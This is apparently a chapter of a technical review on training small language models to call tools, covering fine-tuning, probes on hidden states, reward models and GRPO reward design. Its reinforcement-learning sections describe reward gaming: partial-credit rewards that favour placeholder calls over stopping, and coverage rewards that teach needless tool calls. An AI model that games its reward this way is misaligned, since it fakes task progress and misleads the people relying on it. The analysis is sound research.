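SFT can also teach a very small model to format its output reliably. Kavathekar and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to fine-tune the five small models that had struggled with the output format. They trained on 55,000 examples from a Salesforce data set and kept the other 5,000 for testing. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B wrote valid JSON in 7% of its replies with no examples in the prompt, 89% with three examples, and 99% after training. Phi-3 Mini went from 0% to almost 100%. After training, the two models got every part of the answer right in 81% and 83% of cases, respectively. Adding random characters to the request lowered DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy by 13 points with examples in the prompt, but by only about 1 point after fine-tuning.

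The other three models, Phi-2, StarCoder2 3B and Stable Code 3B, produced no valid JSON after training. Their replies broke the format or ran on past the correct answer into unrelated text. One possible cause is that these three were base models, while the two that succeeded had already been trained to follow instructions. Another is a common mistake in training code that leaves the end marker out of the loss, so the model never learns to finish a reply. Kavathekar and colleagues did not investigate either cause.

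The gains also shrank when the models ran on a phone development kit. On 100 test requests, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, compressed to 4 bits, wrote valid JSON only 41% of the time. Compression alone can't explain this, because the version without fine-tuning improved on the kit, from 7% to 40%. The phone software probably formatted the prompts differently.

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee fine-tuned a far smaller model, FunctionGemma, on about 8,500 synthetic examples of phone control. The examples covered 15 tools for tasks such as sending messages, changing the brightness and opening apps. Software checked that every call named a real tool and had the required arguments in the right type, but nobody ran the calls. On 965 further examples, the share with every name and argument exactly right rose from 29.3% to 76.5%, and the share with the right tool names rose from 49% to 100%.

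Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trace most of the remaining errors to two yes-or-no fields that the model tended to leave out. The others came from reformatted phone numbers, reworded messages and, occasionally, calls in the wrong order. When they let the phone software fill in the two fields with defaults and stopped penalising differences in other optional arguments, the score rose to 100%. They describe both fields as optional, but their schema list marks one as required, so a strict harness would still reject a call without it. The model got none of the 42 test cases that start with a phone call exactly right, although its training examples should have taught it to include the field, so a fault in the template or parser may be involved.

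The 100% score was on a narrow task. The same teacher wrote the training and test examples, for the same 15 tools, and every example has just one user message. A model also trained on Google's seven phone tools kept the 76.5% score and scored 82.3% on Google's tools. Google's specialist version scored 90.3% on Google's tools but only 17.2% on the new ones, less than the model had scored before any specialist training.

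### The 350-million-parameter model that beat ChatGPT

Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at Amazon got a much more surprising result with a model of similar size. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a general text model that Meta released in 2022, for a single pass over ToolBench. It then passed 77.6% of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, while ChatGPT passed 26.0% and the much larger ToolLLaMA 30.2%. They conclude that targeted training can matter more than size.

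The similarity between the training and test tools can't explain the result. According to Qin and colleagues, 500 of the test requests use tools from the training data, 200 use new tools from familiar categories and 400 use tools from new categories. OPT-350M did about equally well on tools it had seen (77.2%) and on new ones (77.8%). Even the new tools and requests resemble the training data, because all the tools come from the same marketplace and ChatGPT wrote all the requests. But ToolLLaMA, which has twenty times as many parameters, also trained on ToolBench, so it should have benefited just as much from this similarity.

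The opponents' scores are unusually low. This table compares them with the pass rates in the original ToolBench paper, in percent. "Single path" means the model makes one attempt from start to finish, and "search" means it can go back and try another route.

| Model and method | Jhandi and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, single path | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| ToolLLaMA, single path | 16.3 | 29.0 |
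| ChatGPT, single path | 26.0 | 40.2 |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 30.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT, search | not tested | 64.8 |
| GPT-4, search | not tested | 71.1 |
| OPT-350M, fine-tuned | 77.6 | not tested |

Jhandi and colleagues ran ChatGPT without the search method that had raised its score by about 25 points, and they did not include GPT-4. Their baselines appear to date from a time when many of ToolBench's tools had stopped working. *StableToolBench* (2024) found that only 44.4% of ToolBench's functions still returned a result by 2024, and it re-ran some of the models on one group of test requests. ChatGPT without search passed 35.2%, ToolLLaMA with search passed 34.0%, and ToolLLaMA without search passed 15.0%. Jhandi and colleagues report similar rates on the same group, at 33.0%, 32.5% and 16.0% respectively.

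Jhandi and colleagues write that they evaluated all models under the same conditions and that the scoring needed no live tools, but they don't explain where the tools' results came from. The scores would look much as they do if the other models had to work with broken tools while OPT-350M could write plausible results itself. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened. It also lists a maximum length of 8,192 tokens for every model, although Meta built OPT-350M for at most 2,048.

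The judge was ChatGPT, which decided whether each written solution had met the request. Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's verdicts agreed with people's 87.1% of the time. *AnyTool* (2024) measured only 73.9% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and 96.5% for GPT-4. The version matters too. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), ToolLLaMA passed 32% of requests with one version of GPT-3.5 as judge and 51% with another. ToolBench's own scoring has a further weakness, which *EcoAct* (2024) describes. If the judge decides that the available tools can't solve a request, the request counts as a pass:

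pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

Jhandi and colleagues don't say whether they used this formula. Their study shows that a tiny model can learn to write solutions in ToolBench's style that satisfy ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence that the model would complete more real tasks than ChatGPT. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the training data matches the scoring so closely that the model's performance on other tools is uncertain.

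### Why format comes more easily than judgement

SFT is so good at teaching a format because its loss trains nearly the same patterns in every example. In the example call to `Search_Car_Location`, most of the roughly 25 tokens are brackets, quotation marks, field names and pieces of the tool's name, all of which the schema and the format determine.

Whether a model calls a tool depends on about one token, the first of its reply. Suppose 95 of every 100 training examples begin with a call and the other five with a question to the user. A model that ignored the request and always gave a call a 95% probability would add about 0.2 to the loss on the first token, or less than 0.01 per token over a 25-token reply. So a model can reach a very low loss without learning when to reply with a question.

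To know when to ask a question, a model must also notice what is missing. If the car-rental user gives no return date, the rest of the conversation looks just like one that should lead to a call. A model can best learn the difference from pairs of examples that are identical except for the missing value. SAP's harder versions provide these, but they helped only a little. SAP's data raised Qwen3 4B's score on tasks with a missing value by 9 points with the harder versions and 7 without them. On tasks with a missing tool, it gained 2 points with them and nothing without. Granite 4.1 3B got worse at both kinds of task after training on DiGiT-TC data, even though that data includes clarifying questions. None of the models Kovalenko and Redchych trained learned to ask about an ambiguous contact.

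A model can learn the simpler rule that it shouldn't call a tool when none fits. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on nearly every question that needed none in Soni's test, but Greenstein and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise its score on such questions in BFCL from 1.3% to 92.9%. However, the same fine-tuned model got only 31.2% right on the no-call examples in APIGen's data, and a model trained on ToolACE data got 28.5%. How well these models learned to hold back seems to depend on the kind of request they were trained on. A model can also hold back too often. In Soni's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 never made an unnecessary call but skipped the tool on 18.9% of the questions that needed one.

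Stopping at the right time raises a similar problem. In the car-rental task, the training data contains the correct list of cars followed by the correct call to `Get_Packages`, so the model learns to continue from correct steps. In use, it has to continue from its own calls, and after a wrong id or an error message it may be in a situation that no example covered. Examples with simulated errors, like those in DiGiT-TC, cover some of these cases. But the loss only compares each token with a reference, so it does not penalise a model for leaving the task unfinished if it stops after the list of cars and never gets the user a price. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores the model's own attempts.

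## Using a model's internal signals to find wrong arguments

A company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own tools may have thousands of logged requests but few correct calls, because an expert has to write or check each call. The company could train the model on the model's own answers to those requests, but many would be wrong, and a schema check would pass nearly all of the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to separate the good answers from the bad.

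### Scoring a value before the model writes it

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer works on. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. When the model has written `"vehicle_id": ` and is about to write the id, the hidden state at that point reflects everything in the context so far. Yu and colleagues feed it to a probe, here a logistic regression, which is one of the simplest kinds of classifier:

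*r* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so *r* is the estimated chance that the argument value will be right. To find *w* and *b*, Yu and colleagues have the model answer each request several times, using requests whose correct calls are known, and label every argument value it writes as right or wrong. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers fit one probe per layer and keep the best, which sits about two thirds of the way through the network.

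The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.986 on the kind of calls it was fitted to. The probability that the model itself gave to its tokens, a common measure of confidence, reached 0.914.

Token probability is a weak signal in tool calls because models give nearly every token a high probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) measured an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls by eight small models, compared with 0.71 in the same models' answers to general-knowledge questions. The best of the standard confidence measures they tested had an AUC of about 0.76 for whole calls.

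The probe could get a high AUC without being able to compare two values for the same argument, just by learning that the model usually gets dates right and often gets vehicle ids wrong. This matters little for filtering training data but a lot for choosing between several attempts at the same call.

### Weaker results in other studies

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, had tried a similar idea earlier. They read the last layer's hidden states after the model had finished a call, and a small neural network gave one verdict on the whole call. They counted a call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments differed from a reference. As a comparison, they sampled the same call three times and checked whether the results agreed. All figures are percentages:

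| Model | Calls that were wrong | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Wrong calls the detector caught | Wrong calls that sampling caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B (mid-size) | 24 | 86 | 76 | 53 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 73 | 57 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 74 | 83 | 62 | 45 |

For Qwen 7B, the detector was less accurate than a rule that approves every call, and only about a third of the calls it flagged were wrong. Qwen 7B was also the only one of the three models for which the detector caught more of the wrong calls than sampling did. Healy and colleagues write that it catches more errors on all three, but they compare the detector's average over right and wrong calls with sampling's rate on wrong calls alone. The detector does take less computation, because it needs no extra samples. The scores for two of the models cover all 2,411 calls in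 the data set, although the paper describes holding out 20% for testing. If those scores include calls used in training, they are too high.

The choice of layer may have hurt the detector. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested probes on 18 models and found that middle and late layers worked better than the last layer. Most probes had an AUC above 0.80, but for models of about 8 billion parameters, catching 90% of the wrong calls meant also flagging 50–60% of the correct ones. Qwen3 8B got 11% of its calls wrong in their test, so about five of every six flagged calls would be false alarms.

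The signal looks even weaker in longer runs. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested three models on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* In ordinary runs, their probes had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for a measure based on token probabilities. The differences were not statistically significant, and the probes had little training data and used the last layer.

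Probes also do badly on data unlike their training data. The AUC of Yu and colleagues' probes fell to 0.770 for Qwen3 8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B on the dependent calls of NESTFUL. When Yeats and colleagues trained probes on one set of tool calls and tested them on another, AUC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that error probes carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Yu and colleagues therefore fit a new probe for each domain, which requires new labelled calls.

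### Training on the answers that score well

The first use of the probe is to make a small labelled set go further. Yu and colleagues call the method probe-filtered bootstrapped training, and it has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on the labelled requests.
2. Fit the probe to this fine-tuned model, using the same labelled requests.
3. Have the model answer each unlabelled request seven times, once with its most likely tokens and six times with some randomness.
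4. Score each answer by the average of *r* over its arguments. For each request, keep the best answer only if its score passes a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95.
5. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on the labelled requests plus the kept answers.

They tested this on ParamBench and six other sets, among them BFCL, NESTFUL and ComplexFuncBench, with 150 to 500 labelled requests for each. This table gives exact match, in percent, averaged over the seven sets:

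| Model (base version) | Untrained | Fine-tuned on labelled requests | Plus all of its own answers | Plus answers the probe selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36.5 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.0 | 56.1 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.6 | 43.2 | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.9 | 51.3 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 59.6 |

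Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 32 of the 40 points gained. Probe-selected answers added another 8 on average and improved the score in all 35 combinations of model and data set.

Two other filters did worse than no filter. Keeping the answers with the highest token probability gave an average of 44.2%, and keeping the most common answer gave 48.9%. Some of these runs collapsed; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 72.8% to 1.9% on one set after training on answers chosen by token probability. A drop that large looks more like the result of failed training than of slightly worse data. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the averages may exaggerate the probe's lead over the other filters.

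### Choosing among several calls at run time

The probe can also help without any retraining. In probe-guided reranking, the model writes its most likely call and up to 12 sampled ones, and the probe scores the arguments in each. There are three ways to build the final call:

- **Pick a whole call:** the harness sends the call with the highest average score. This works if at least one call is entirely right.
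- **Pick each value:** the harness takes the list of arguments from one call and fills each from whichever call scored best on it. The vehicle id might come from one call and the search key from another.
- **Pick the set of fields:** the harness keeps the values of the most likely call but drops doubtful arguments, such as a driver's age that the user never mentioned.

Yu and colleagues choose among these for each domain by comparing them on training data. Reranking added an average of 4.6 points across two benchmarks to models already trained with the probe. The gain was about 6 points on ParamBench and 1 point on ComplexFuncBench. For the Qwen3 8B model in the table, it was 4.4 points on ParamBench and at most 1 point on each of the other six sets.

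The probe's position may explain part of this. It reads the hidden state before the model writes the value, so two sampled calls that are identical up to that point get the same score even if their values differ. Orgad and colleagues make the same objection to reading a state before the answer begins. A call to `Search_Car_Location` has only one argument, so the candidates were identical up to the value and the probe could not rank them. On ParamBench, the prompt asks for written reasoning before the arguments, so the text before the value differs between samples. On the other sets, the model writes only the arguments.

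Some of the gain is also format repair. Among chat models without fine-tuning, reranking raised Llama 3.1 8B's field score on ParamBench by 16.8 points, mostly by fixing the structure of its calls, which a schema check could also do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that surface features alone can match a probe when reranking answers to questions without tools. The probe picked a right answer in 34 of 39 cases, and a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length, did so in 35. Yu and colleagues did not compare their probe with such a selector.

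### Against specialised and frontier models

With both methods, Qwen3 8B averaged 62.5% over the seven sets. Hammer 2.1 7B, the best of four open models of similar size trained specifically for tool calls, averaged 40.8%. On ParamBench, however, the two tied at 33.1%, and Hammer scored slightly higher without examples in its prompt. Hammer trailed by the most on sets such as API-Bank, where Qwen3 8B had trained on examples from the same collection and Hammer had only three such examples in its prompt.

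The four frontier models also had three examples each. These are their exact-match scores in percent:

| Test set | Qwen3 8B, both methods | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen-3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 33.1 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| NESTFUL | 38.8 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 31.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 82.4 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| xLAM (APIGen's data) | 83.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
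| BFCL | 75.5 | 63.8 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| API-Bank | 81.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 42.5 | 45.3 | 42.5 | 45.9 | 46.5 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their model reaches the frontier level on all seven sets. It leads on three, but on ParamBench it trails all four models, by up to 8 points. ParamBench is also the set whose test tools are guaranteed to be new to the trained model. On BFCL and API-Bank, the training and test examples come from the same pool, so fine-tuning can teach the conventions that exact match rewards, such as how to write a city's name. Nobody fine-tuned the frontier models, so the comparison reflects the benefit of training on a few hundred local examples more than the models' ability.

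The task also covers only part of tool use. Yu and colleagues converted the six outside sets to ParamBench's format, so the model can't choose a wrong tool or be affected by its own earlier mistakes. They also cut each earlier tool result in those sets to 280 characters. A vehicle id further down a list of cars would then be missing from the input, which may be why every model in the table scores below 50% on ComplexFuncBench.

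Other work suggests that a probe could also help decide whether to call a tool at all, a decision that Yu and colleagues left out. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, predicted from the hidden state whether a model would fail without a tool, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. They then used the prediction to choose an opening sentence for each reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

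### Smaller gains for chat models

The 19.7% starting point is the average for base models, and the chat versions do much better. These are exact-match scores for chat models before and after probe-filtered training, without reranking:

| Chat model | Test set | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | ParamBench | 31.7 | 24.6 to 33.8 in five set-ups |
| Qwen3 14B | ParamBench | 26.3 | 33.1 and 38.2 in two runs |
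| Qwen3 8B | ComplexFuncBench | 35.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | ComplexFuncBench | 36.6 | 41.8 |

On ParamBench, the untrained chat version of Qwen3 8B beat the base version after the full training procedure (28.7%), and training the chat version brought no clear gain. In the other three rows, that training added about 5 to 12 points, which is useful but much less than the 40-point rise in the headline average.

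Most of the hardest calls are still wrong after training. On ParamBench's fifth difficulty level, the base Qwen3 8B got none of the 52 test calls right after ordinary fine-tuning and about six (12%) right with both of Yu and colleagues' methods. Training on a model's own answers can only reinforce calls that it sometimes gets right.

### A separate judge

A second model can do the probe's two jobs without access to hidden states. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to score tool calls. They used 180,000 examples, each pairing a correct call with a wrong one. When the 14-billion-parameter model picked the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3 8B, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 6.8 points to 70.5%.

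The judge also worked as a filter for training data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.0% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, 62.5% after fine-tuning on the half that the judge scored highest, and 58.4% after fine-tuning on a random half.

Unlike Yu and colleagues' probe, the judge did not need refitting for each benchmark. It needs much more memory to run, since it may be larger than the model it checks. It can also pick worse calls in longer tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, xLAM-2 8B scored 67.0% with its own most likely calls and 61.6% with the judge's choices.

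## Reinforcement learning on multi-step tool use

A judge or probe that picks the best of several attempts must do so again for every request. Reinforcement learning instead compares attempts during training and changes the model to produce the better ones more often. Each attempt's score can depend on the whole run.

### A group of attempts at one task

Most studies of small models use GRPO, group relative policy optimization. On a tool task, one round of it works like this:

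1. The model attempts the same task several times, with some randomness. Cheng and colleagues use 16 attempts.
2. The harness runs the calls in each attempt and returns the results, until the model stops.
3. A program gives each attempt *i* a reward *rᵢ*.
4. The training software compares each reward with the rest of the group: *Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation.
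5. It then adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and those with a negative *Aᵢ* less likely.

The quantity that the last step tries to increase is the average of

min(*ρᵢ* × *Aᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*)

Here *ρᵢ* is the probability of the attempt under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. Once the ratio has moved by *ε* in the intended direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective, so a single lucky attempt can't change the model much.

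The simplest reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, every *Aᵢ* is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often on long tasks because the chance of a perfect run shrinks with every call. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B completed 5% of the travel tasks. If each attempt had that chance, 44% of groups of 16 would contain no success. For Llama 3.1 8B, which completed 0.1%, the figure would be 98%. The real shares would be higher, because successes cluster in the easier tasks. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from failures, reports that without partial credit, all attempts received the same reward on 38% of its training tasks.

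An all-or-nothing reward also gives very different failures the same score. A car-rental run that finds the airport and the cars but then sends the placeholder "vehicle_id_here" scores zero, just like a run that never calls a tool.

### Partial credit for one step

In April 2025, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, divided the reward for a single step into parts. The model earns credit for naming the right tools, for using the right argument names and for each correct value. A further point depends on whether the reply has its reasoning, calls and answer in the required layout. They trained on 4,000 examples and cut longer conversations into single steps, so the model always continued from a correct history. These are overall scores on version 3 of BFCL, in percent:

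| Model | Untrained | SFT on the same examples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

GRPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning for the Qwen models and matched it for Llama. Most of the gain came from single calls. On multi-turn tasks, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 4% to 18%, while the other three models stayed below 4%.

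When Qian and colleagues replaced the divided reward with an exact match on everything, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.7% and Llama 36.0%, about 8 to 9 points less than before. The 3-billion Qwen model lost less than 2 points. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, found instead that a plain reward of 1 or 0 worked best for Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger model gets a single call exactly right often enough that most groups contain both successes and failures, so it doesn't need partial credit. It probably would need partial credit on a chain of five dependent calls.

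### Partial credit for a chain

Cheng and colleagues extended partial credit to whole chains in March 2026. Their reward has two halves. The first scores each call the model makes by comparing it with the matching call in a reference solution:

*a* = ⅓ × (name right) + ⅓ × *s* + ⅓ × (all values right)

The items in brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false. The structure score *s* is the share of the reference call's arguments that are present, multiplied by the share of those that have the right type. A second check, *e*, is 1 if the call runs without an error and 0 if it doesn't. Over the *K* calls in an attempt, the call score is:

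*R*(calls) = (1/*K*) × Σ (*aₖ* + *eₖ*) / 2

The other half scores the order of the calls. For each of the *T* steps in the reference solution, the software looks for the first call to the same function, whatever its arguments. The step earns credit only if that call exists and every call it depends on came earlier:

*R*(order) = (1/*T*) × Σ (step *i* found) × Π (prerequisite *j* found before step *i*)

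Because the last part is a product, one missing prerequisite reduces a step's credit to zero. The total reward is the average of the two halves.

Suppose the model skips `Search_Car_Rentals` in the car-rental task. It finds the airport and then calls `Get_Packages` with an invented vehicle id and search key. The first step earns ordering credit because it has no prerequisites. The second earns none because the call is missing, and the third earns none because its prerequisite is missing, so the ordering score is 1/3. The location search gets a full call score. `Get_Packages` has the right name and structure but wrong values, and it fails to run, so it scores (2/3 + 0) / 2, or 1/3. The average over the two calls is 2/3, and the total reward is 1/2. Here is that attempt beside three others:

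| Attempt | Call score | Ordering score | Reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three calls right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three calls, but "vehicle_id_here" in the last | 0.78 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| First two calls right, then stops | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Middle call missing | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

The graduated reward gives the three failures different scores, so the model can learn even from a group with no successes. But it rewards the placeholder more than stopping. In a group of these four attempts, the placeholder run has an *A* of +0.45, so training makes it more likely. Training makes it less likely only when correct runs are common enough to push the average reward above 0.89.

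Other designs keep partial credit further below the reward for success. In *Bench2Robust*, an unfinished run earns at most 0.3, so completing two of the three car-rental calls would earn 0.2. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write a plan before it acts, and multiplies most of the credit for the plan by the quality of the final answer. A well-ordered plan that leads to a wrong answer therefore earns only a small credit for being in the required format. *MATCH* (2026) describes changing the strictness of partial credit during training.

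### A store of recorded responses

Training needs many thousands of tool calls, and a live travel site is slow, costs money and changes its prices. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded more than 100,000 real responses from 40 Booking.com functions. They wrote over 100 templates for chains of calls that depend on earlier results, and ran each chain in full so that the later calls were recorded too. In training, the harness looks up each call by its function and arguments and returns the saved response. An unrecorded call returns an error such as "No results found", and separate checks catch faults such as a badly formatted date.

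The store also supplies the training tasks. For a car rental, a program picks a recorded location search, then a recorded rental search that used coordinates from the location search, then a package lookup that used a vehicle id and search key from the rental search. A language model then writes a user request containing exactly the values the user has to supply. Every task is solvable because it is built from recorded calls, but the requests follow the recorded values closely and probably vary less than real ones.

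The store can also reject a reasonable call just because nobody recorded it. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar et al., 2026) avoids this with 20 working simulations of services such as banking, email and shopping, with 343 tools in total. The simulations keep track of changes, so a transfer lowers the balance and a later payment can fail for lack of money.

### Results on seen and unseen requests

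Cheng and colleagues first trained and tested each model on the same 100 requests from ComplexFuncBench. They then trained on generated requests and tested on all 1,000 from the benchmark, none of which the model had seen. The scores are turn accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, same 100 requests | 37.5 | not tested | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same 100 requests | 16.7 | not tested | 33.8 |
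| Qwen3 8B, unseen requests | 34.4 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unseen requests | 13.4 | 11.5 | 25.8 |

The first two rows show that a model can learn something from the reward and the store, but they give little evidence about how it would do on new tasks. Qwen3 8B completed only about half of the required turns even after practising on the test requests. One published case suggests that it partly learned the wording of the reference answers. The untrained model searched for "Tokyo anime" and failed, while the trained one wrote "Anime, Tokyo", as the reference does.

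On unseen requests, Qwen2.5 7B gains a lot, but the gain for Qwen3 8B is small enough to doubt. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in ten ways, varying the method, the number of examples and the learning rate. Nine left it worse than before training, and the tenth reached 36.4%. In a separate experiment on the amount of data, what seems to be the same set-up reached only 32.4%. More examples per template didn't help, and the researchers think a wider range of templates would matter more.

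Results also varied by type of task, which the average doesn't show. Qwen3 8B rose from 52.6% to 58.6% on car rentals and from 49.8% to 60.7% on attractions, but fell from 27.6% to 25.9% on tasks that combine several kinds of booking.

This table shows where Qwen3 8B's runs went wrong, in percent. The first row covers all its calls, the next two cover arguments in calls to the right function, and the last three cover where unfinished runs stopped.

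| Error | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | 15.0 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Wrong value taken from the request | 14.7 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Wrong value taken from an earlier result | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Stopped after a correct call | 17.2 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Stopped after a wrong function | 12.9 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Stopped after a wrong value | 24.8 | 27.7 | 22.1 |

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO made the model less likely to stop after a correct call. Both reduced errors in values taken from earlier results, though supervised fine-tuning reduced them slightly more. Neither improved the choice of function much, and after calling a wrong function, the GRPO model stopped more often than before.

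### Why the reward needs both halves

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with each half of the reward alone and tested it on the same 100 requests. Turn accuracy was 52.1% with both halves, 37.5% with only the ordering score, and 32.2% with only the call score. The ordering score alone did no better than the untrained model, and the call score alone did worse.

Both failures follow from how the scores are computed. The call score is an average over the calls the model makes, so a model that finds the airport correctly and then stops scores 1. Training on this score alone made individual calls nearly perfect but left tasks unfinished. The ordering score depends only on function names, so a model can get full marks even with the wrong dates and the wrong car. After training on it alone, about 90% of the model's calls ran, but only about 52% matched the reference.

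Needless calls don't affect the ordering score and lower the call score only slightly. A call that runs without error but matches nothing in the reference scores 1/2, so adding one to a perfect three-call run lowers the total reward only from 1 to 0.94. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that rewards for covering the required steps teach models to call too much, since each extra call is another chance to match a step. They subtract a penalty once the number of calls exceeds a budget of 1.5 times the number in the reference, rounded up, which would be five calls for the car-rental task. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found the same tendency with a reward that depended only on the final answer. As Qwen2.5 7B trained on mathematics problems with a tool, its use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem, and smaller models increased their use even faster.

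With the budget and three other terms in the reward, four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters improved by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3 4B gained 10.2 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 3.7, but Qwen3 8B gained only 0.9 and Granite 4.1 8B gained only 0.1. Qwen3 8B also gained little in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

### A test on other tools

Cheng and colleagues also ran their best Qwen3 8B on BFCL v4, whose tools have nothing to do with travel. The scores, in percent, are for the model's own tool-call format:

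| Part of BFCL v4 | Untrained | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Memory | 17.4 | 21.7 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Multi-turn tasks with a tool missing | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| Multi-turn tasks with a value missing | 32.5 | 36.5 |
| Single-turn, makers' questions | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Single-turn, users' questions | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Overall | 41.6 | 43.4 |

The training did carry over to unfamiliar tools on web search and memory tasks, which need a series of calls, though performance started very low. Losses on other multi-turn tasks were small except when a needed tool was missing.

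### Training a small model to choose tools

Choosing the right tool improved least in the Booking.com experiments, perhaps because their reward covers so many things at once. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trains only that skill. The model splits a request into steps, an ordinary keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one without calling it.

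GRPO trains the two decisions separately. A choice of tool earns 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. A plan earns a reward that depends on what the search finds:

- Precision is the share of steps whose search finds a needed tool that no earlier step has found.
- Recall adds 1/rank for each needed tool found, where the rank is its place in the search results, and divides by the number of needed tools.
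- The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a user wants a flight and a hotel, and the searches rank the flight tool first and the hotel tool second, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and the reward is 0.86. An unnecessary third step would lower precision to 2/3 and the reward to 0.71.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 20,093 requests from ToolBench and tested them on 2,124 others that use the same 1,419 tools. A model succeeds on a request only if it picks every needed tool and no others. After supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded on 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 402-billion-parameter model from April 2025, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods. But Maverick had no training on ToolBench and wrote the small models' training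 examples, so the comparison mostly shows the value of practice on one collection of tools.

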